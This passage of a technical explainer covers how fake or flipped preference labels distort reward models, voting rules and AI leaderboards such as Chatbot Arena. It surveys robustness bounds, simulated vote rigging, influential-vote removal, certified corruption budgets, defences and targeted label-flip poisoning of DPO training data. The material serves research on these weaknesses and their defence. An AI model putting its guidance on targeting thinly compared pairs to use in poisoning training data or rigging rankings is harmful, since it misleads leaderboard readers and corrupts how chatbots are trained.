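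If an answer appears in N comparisons with evenly matched rivals, one false win raises its reward by roughly 2/N. That is 0.1 for an answer with 20 comparisons and 0.001 for one with 2,000.

Pairs with few labels are most dangerous when they are the only link between two groups of answers. Suppose answer A is in one group, B is in the other, and seven of ten people prefer A. The fit then sets r_A − r_B to ln(7/3), or 0.85, and every comparison between the groups depends on this gap. Adding four false labels for B reduces the gap to zero. If the link had 1,000 labels with the same split, those four would reduce it by only 0.013.

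A pair with few labels matters less when both answers have also been compared many times with other answers, because the standard fit counts each label equally. But a developer who gives every pair equal weight to restore the Borda order creates a new weakness, because a label on a pair with ten labels then counts about a hundred times as much as a label on a pair with 1,000.

Many data sets have the minimum possible coverage. In the public helpfulness and harmlessness data that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, each conversation has two possible final responses and one label, so one false label reverses all the direct evidence about that conversation. How far the error spreads depends on the shared parameters. This arithmetic leaves out their effect, which only experiments with poisoned feedback can measure.

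### Bounds for corrupted labels

Learning theorists keep the shared parameters but assume that an adversary corrupts existing labels, and then limit the total error.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The adversary may inspect all n comparisons and change up to a share α of the labels, where α is below one half. Each label also goes through a privacy step, the same randomiser as in the earlier two-option vote. If the corruption comes before the privacy step, the error in the learned weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

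(α + c/√n) / (γξ), where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

If the corruption comes afterwards, α becomes cα. At ε = 1, c is 2.16, and at ε = 0.5 it is 4.08.

More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so even unlimited honest labels don't remove the damage from a fixed share of false ones. ξ measures how well the comparisons cover every combination of features. Thin coverage makes ξ small, and halving ξ doubles the bound. γ falls quickly as the possible rewards get larger, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens and a small change in the labels then corresponds to a large change in reward.

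A label changed after the privacy step counts c times as much, on average, as one changed before it, because the fit scales up every report to correct for that step. A disguised view does more harm than a fake ballot that goes through the randomiser for the same reason.

The paper's GPT2-large experiment, mentioned earlier, flips a random 10% of labels. A larger model then judges how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before this training:

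| Privacy level | Corruption before the privacy step | Corruption after the privacy step |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 69.6% ± 5.1 | 65.4% ± 5.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 64.4% ± 2.8 | 58.6% ± 2.6 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs. The difference at ε = 1 could easily be chance, while the one at ε = 0.5 is more convincing. Part of the explanation is that more of the final labels are wrong when the corruption comes last (about 34.2% at ε = 1) than when it comes first (about 31.5%). An adversary who chose which labels to flip might do much more harm in either order.

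#### Tighter bounds and a different adversary

If nothing guarantees good coverage, the same paper's bound depends on √α instead of α. For 1% corruption, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to flexible models such as neural networks by replacing the usual loss function with squared error. The usual loss has no upper limit, so one false label that contradicts a confident prediction can outweigh many honest ones. If the model gives an answer a 99.9% chance of winning and that answer is labeled the loser, the usual loss is 6.9. The squared error is just under 1 and can never exceed 1.

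*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) shows that this method is more robust to corruption than its original proof suggested. The next table compares the corruption terms, leaving out constants and the coverage factors, which differ between papers.

| Source | Before the privacy step | After the privacy step | Values at α = 1%, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Unified Theoretical Analysis*, without a coverage guarantee | √α | c√α | 0.10 and 0.22 |
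| Zhou and colleagues | √α | √(cα) | 0.10 and 0.15 |
| Weng and colleagues | α | cα | 0.01 and 0.02 |

The improved bounds are for a weaker adversary than the one in the first row. Zhou and colleagues and Weng and colleagues both use the Huber model, in which each label independently has probability α of coming from a bad source. The bad source can give any answer, but it can't choose which comparisons to corrupt. The bounds therefore don't cover an adversary who concentrates false labels on a few rarely compared pairs.

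None of the bounds directly gives the number of false labels that a system can withstand, partly because the constants are unspecified. The bounds also describe altered labels, not added ones. As with ballots, altering a label can move the gap twice as far as adding one, so in the population above, 1,540 altered labels would have the same effect as 3,080 added ones. An adversary who only alters labels is limited to the comparisons that honest people made, while one who adds data can also choose which pairs of answers to compare, and may even write the answers.

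The Huber model describes added labels if they are spread across pairs in the same proportions as the honest ones. In that case, α is the fraction of all labels that are false, f/(n + f).

### Would another rule resist false votes better?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want to replace Borda-like reward learning because it can overrule a majority. In their colour example, three of five people rank blue first, but another colour wins.

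One proposal is to use a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for giving each answer. If you draw one answer from the lottery and another from any other set of probabilities, people prefer the lottery's answer at least half the time. An answer that beats every other answer by a majority gets probability 1. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards such a lottery from comparisons, without first giving each answer a reward.

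This removes one way of attacking Borda, since adding an option like green no longer changes the result between red and blue. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues test resistance to irrelevant options, not to false votes. In the population with weak agreement, the leader beats every rival, so the lottery changes when the runner-up gains a majority over the leader. That takes about 1,110 false rankings or the same number of false comparisons, as it does for Copeland. The lottery is therefore harder to attack than Borda when voters submit complete rankings, but easier when they submit freely chosen comparisons.

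When majorities form a cycle, false votes for an option can lower its probability in a lottery. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by ten votes. The lottery gives each a probability of one third. If an adversary adds ten votes for A over B, A's probability falls to a quarter and C's rises to a half, because the added votes weaken B, the only option that beats C.

#### What the welfare bounds leave out

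Defenders of Borda can point to how well its winner serves the voters overall. Researchers measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the average benefit of the best option and that of the chosen one. Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries have the lowest possible distortion when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and give a much weaker guarantee for Borda. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, narrow the gap. They prove that Borda's distortion is at most

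η × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η)

where a larger η means that people's choices reflect their true preferences more reliably. This is at most twice the best possible value for a broad class of randomised rules, however many options there are. Copeland has the same upper bound.

The argument matters less for security, because both guarantees assume that every vote comes from a real person whose choices are noisy. A rule can be nearly optimal for honest voters and still be easy to attack. At η = 1, a person who gets the greatest possible benefit from one answer and none from another picks the better one only 73% of the time. A fake account picks its target every time, so each of its comparisons carries as much weight, on average, as 2.16 of that person's.

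#### Strength of feeling

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that don't mention a grant for poorer students, although those students would benefit greatly from knowing about it. A Borda-like fit gives answers that mention the grant a low reward. The researchers prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

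Asking people for numerical ratings and averaging them would solve this if everyone were honest. But if the scale has no limit, one false rating can move the average as far as the adversary likes. Comparisons give every account the same limited influence, so leaving out how strongly people feel also limits the damage a fake account can do. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rating scale with fixed ends is a compromise, although a fake account can still give the highest and lowest ratings more often than real people do.

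They propose learning a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree, and the developer can then rank answers by a cautious estimate from near the bottom of the range. They trained models on a mixture of labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick chatbots. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, compared with 13.4% for the most cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

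Nobody in that experiment submitted false labels. A wide range of rewards could help a developer find an attack, but cautious ranking also lets an adversary lower a good answer's score just by making it look controversial. If an answer's rewards follow a normal distribution and the developer scores it by the value that only 1% of them fall below, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 lowers the score by about 1.2, even if the average doesn't change.

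### Annotators who lie

Because the fit behaves like Borda, real annotators have the same reason to misreport as Borda voters, who can gain by ranking a strong rival of their favorite last. Under a strategyproof method, honest labels would always serve each annotator best.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems for learned voting and alignment systems. The closest established technique it reviews comes from auctions. During training, a program searches for the false bid that would gain a bidder the most, and the training objective penalizes that gain. A weak search misses the most profitable false bids, so the auction looks safer than it is. A reward model trained with this technique could fail in the same way.

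Even a perfectly strategyproof method might not stop fake accounts, just as anti-plurality's protection against misreporting doesn't cover fake ballots. A developer therefore needs to limit the number of accounts and labels as well as the rewards for lying.

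## What false feedback has done to reward models and leaderboards

Researchers have measured the effect of false comparisons most thoroughly on public rankings of AI models, because they can download the votes, change a few and recalculate the ranking. The best known is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). A visitor to the site types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by their ratings. In May 2025 the site reported over 3 million votes on more than 400 models.

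In some of these experiments, two votes were enough to change the ranking, while in others it took thousands. Much of the difference comes from how far apart the models were initially.

### Removing or altering a few votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' ratings, removed the most influential votes, and refitted all the ratings to check the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

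Such surprising losses matter because a Bradley–Terry fit sets each model's rating so that its expected wins equal its actual wins. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of beating a weak rival but loses. Removing that vote leaves its actual wins unchanged but cuts its expected wins by 0.9, so its rating must rise to make the two equal again. Removing a loss to an equally rated rival cuts expected wins by only 0.5. In a Borda count, losing to any rival on a ballot lowers a model's score by one point, however weak the rival.

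Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) repeated the search in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, and also altered and added votes. They limited the changes to 5% of each data set. The table shows how many carefully chosen votes changed the top model, with their results in the last two columns.

| Data set | Votes | Removed (Huang and colleagues) | Removed (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Altered | Added |
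|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | no change by 5% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | no change by 5% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | no change by 5% |

These numbers are upper limits because both searches use approximations to pick the votes and can miss a smaller set that would also work. In WebDev Arena, one search needed 179 removals and the other only 18. A result of "No change by 5%" therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is safe.

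MT-Bench was the most robust, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because of its expert judges and carefully written questions. It also has only six models, so each pair of models has many more votes.

In every row the winner accuracy falls to 0, but the loss of winner can be tiny, because a top model that loses its place after two votes was practically tied with the runner-up. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues also required the lower-ranked model to finish ahead with no overlap between the two models' confidence intervals, overturning the ranking took 13 times as many changes on average.

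The full ranking of the models is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Altering 30 votes chosen to do the most damage lowered τ to about 0.985, so about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Removing 30 votes reversed about six pairs, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. The total variation error has no direct equivalent here, because ratings have no fixed top and bottom scores to divide by.

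Random votes do much less harm than targeted ones on leaderboards, as they do in positional counts. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. That 10% is about 3,000 times the share of votes whose removal changed the top model.

### Adding votes to the count

Two teams simulated fake voters in early 2025, using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Neither cast false votes on the live site.

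*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attacker who recognises one model's answers with 95% accuracy and votes only when that model appears. The attacker needed 696 false votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to lift the fifth-placed model to first. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had fewer votes, 381 false votes lifted the last model four places.

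Those 696 votes are 0.04% of all votes, or 3.5% of the 20,071 votes on that model. The second figure is more useful for judging the attack, because votes between other models do little to protect this model's rating. Since the site picks the pairs at random, the attacker would have to hold about 45,000 conversations to cast those 696 votes.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) let the attacker use every vote, including those between two other models. Adding 20,000 false votes, about 1.3% of the total, raised the target models by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker used only votes involving the target. A rise of ten places reverses the order of at least ten of the 8,256 pairs of models. The abstract mentions "hundreds" of votes, but these main results are for 20,000.

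In one test, the target model rose five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new votes. A false vote can lower a rival just above the target, which would also happen if the site simply counted wins. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a vote between two models also slightly changes the ratings of models that have faced them, because the fit estimates all the ratings together.

### Why some leads survive thousands of false votes

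Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, calculate how many false votes it would take to overturn a claim that one model leads another. Suppose the first model wins a share 1/2 + δ of n votes between the two, counting a tie as half a win. It leads by 2δn wins, so 2δn added votes or δn altered ones would erase the lead. A positional count with two options works the same way.

The published number would be lower, because some of the lead may be luck. If the first model wins 60% of 8,000 votes, its lead is 1,600 wins. In simulations, the method typically guaranteed that such a model was really ahead even if about 1,360 votes had been added or 660 altered. The site chooses a small probability that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The guarantee covers attackers who watch the published number and cast all their votes in one burst.

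Khosravi and Huo applied their method to 1.8 million real Arena votes. The order of clearly separated pairs of models could withstand about 1,300 to 2,000 added votes, and the closest of the four pairs they plotted could withstand about 200. When they made claims about all pairs at once, the method couldn't confirm the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even assuming every vote was genuine. These figures count only direct votes between the two models in each pair. Arena's ratings also depend on each model's results against other models, so an attacker could also change the order through votes in those matchups.

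Ordinary confidence intervals gave much less protection. Khosravi and Huo replayed votes for three pairs of models and promoted the slightly weaker model in each. With no attack, 7% of replays produced intervals that wrongly confirmed the weaker model as better. This rose to 40% after 100 added votes and 100% after 400. Their own method for added votes kept the error rate at about 1%, but it failed every time when the attacker altered 100 votes instead. A stricter version, which certifies about half as many votes, withstood both attacks.

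In the week ending 6 September 2026, the site's top two models had 1507 and 1505 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site. A two-point lead means users would prefer the leader's answer about 50.3% of the time. The leader had 27,189 votes and the runner-up 72,099. One false win moves a rating by approximately 2/N, as the last section showed, so about 110 false wins for the runner-up over the leader would close the gap. However, the ratings had margins of error of 5 and 4 points, so readers should already have treated the two models as tied.

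### What the site did, and what its defences cost

Both teams told the site about the problem in 2024, before publishing. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles that are hard for programs to solve. In January 2025 its developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The simulations count how many votes an attacker would have to get past these defences, which might be much harder in practice than in a simulation.

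*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 without defences. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per conversation, or $99,000 for the 45,000 conversations in the earlier example. This defence works less well if the attacker can recognise the target model's answers to any prompt, as the model's developer might.

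Looking for unusual voters catches careless attackers, but an attacker who votes in line with the public ranking whenever the target is absent looks much like an honest voter. The paper suggests publishing slightly wrong ratings so that attackers who copy them can be detected. Adding more noise catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning. The attack still raised the target by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards every honest vote against such a favourite, so the favourite appears to win every time.

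The site's own choices can also change the rankings. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation and had shown some companies' models much more often than others. Arena's operators rejected the study's conclusions. Removing a model removes all its comparisons, which can change other models' ranks without any fake votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from the 57,477-vote set, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

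Developers can also test many private versions of a model and publish only the best, and one developer tested 27. Khosravi and Huo calculate that, after accounting for a choice among 27 versions, a claim can withstand about 35 fewer forged votes.

### How far this is from a positional count

Each Arena vote compares two models, so it takes 8,256 votes to match the number of comparisons in one complete ballot on 129 models. The 1.7 million votes in the 2025 simulations therefore contain about as many comparisons as 206 complete ballots. The 57,477 votes on 64 models are equivalent to fewer than 29 complete ballots on those models. This helps explain why a few votes can matter in a data set that looks large.

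Unequal sampling also breaks the exact match with Borda described in the last section. Popular or newly released models appear more often, so some pairs have many votes and others hardly any.

The votes also come from different prompts, but the main ranking gives each model a single rating, whether people asked it for a poem or a computer program. A false vote on a poem therefore affects how good the model appears to be at everything. A reward model can score answers to different prompts separately, but it uses the same parameters for all of them, so a false vote on one prompt can still distort its scores on others.

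### False labels in training data

False votes can mislead a leaderboard's readers, and false labels in training data can change how a chatbot behaves. Several recent experiments with false labels use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. These experiments usually alter existing labels at random.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) studies labels whose chance of being wrong depends on features of the answers, such as their length. The performance of DPO and SimPO, a related method, fell rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose. It fell less for methods designed for unreliable labels.

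*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that look wrong. The experiment trained a small language model on 19,852 comparisons, with 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped at random, and repeated the training three times at each level. The results compare its answers with those of a model that ordinary DPO trained on unaltered labels:

| Labels flipped | Preferred to ordinary DPO on unaltered labels |
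|---|---|
| 10% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 55.1% |

False labels are unlikely to have improved the chatbot. The new method may suit this model better than ordinary DPO, whatever the labels. The method did find some of the false labels, since a flipped comparison lost 2.4 to 3.2 times as much weight as a correct one. But between 49% and 74% of the weight it removed came from correct labels.

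Random flips are also a mild test. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and 30% of the labels are flipped at random. A still wins 58% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), though the reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32. An adversary who flips only labels that favour A can reverse the order by changing just over 20% of the labels on that pair. If the pair has 100 of the 20,000 labels in a data set, that is 21 labels, or about 0.1% of the total.

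A chatbot that withstands random flips of 30% of its preference labels may still be vulnerable to a much smaller targeted attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies deliberate flips, varying the size of the attack on three data sets. It also examines what happens when the assumed size is wrong, which matters because a developer rarely knows how many labels are false.

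### The nearest test of Borda itself

None of these experiments adds fake ballots to people's rankings and counts the combined set under Borda or Nauru. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its voters are test tasks, each of which ranks AI models by score. A developer who trains a model on a task's questions can move that model to the top of the task's ranking, which is like altering a ballot.

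For each model, they counted how many tasks its developer would have to train on to put it first overall. The table gives the median across models for two sets of tasks. "Mean win rate" produces the same order as Borda when no models tie on a task.

| Tasks needed (median) | Mean win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: 57 subjects, 22 models | 44.5 (78%) | 16 (28%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard: 24 tasks, 4,507 models | 22 (92%) | 13 (54%) |

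Borda looks very safe here, but Gordienko and colleagues study a weaker attacker than one who adds whole ballots. The developer can raise one model but can't move the leader to last place. With 22 models, moving an 11th-placed model to first on one task gains it ten points and costs the leader at most one, so the gap closes by at most 11. A fake ballot that ranks the model first and the leader last closes it by 21. The median model also starts far behind the leader, while an adversary who only wants a different winner can back the runner-up.

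Adding models can be an easier way to manipulate a Borda-like ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Perlitz and colleagues showed that a developer can raise a model's mean win rate by entering many slightly weaker versions of it. Suppose model A beats model T on 60% of tasks, and T's developer enters one copy that always finishes just behind T. A now averages 1.2 wins per task, 0.6 against each rival. T averages 1.4, because it beats A on 40% of tasks and its own copy on all of them, so T ranks first even though none of the scores are false.
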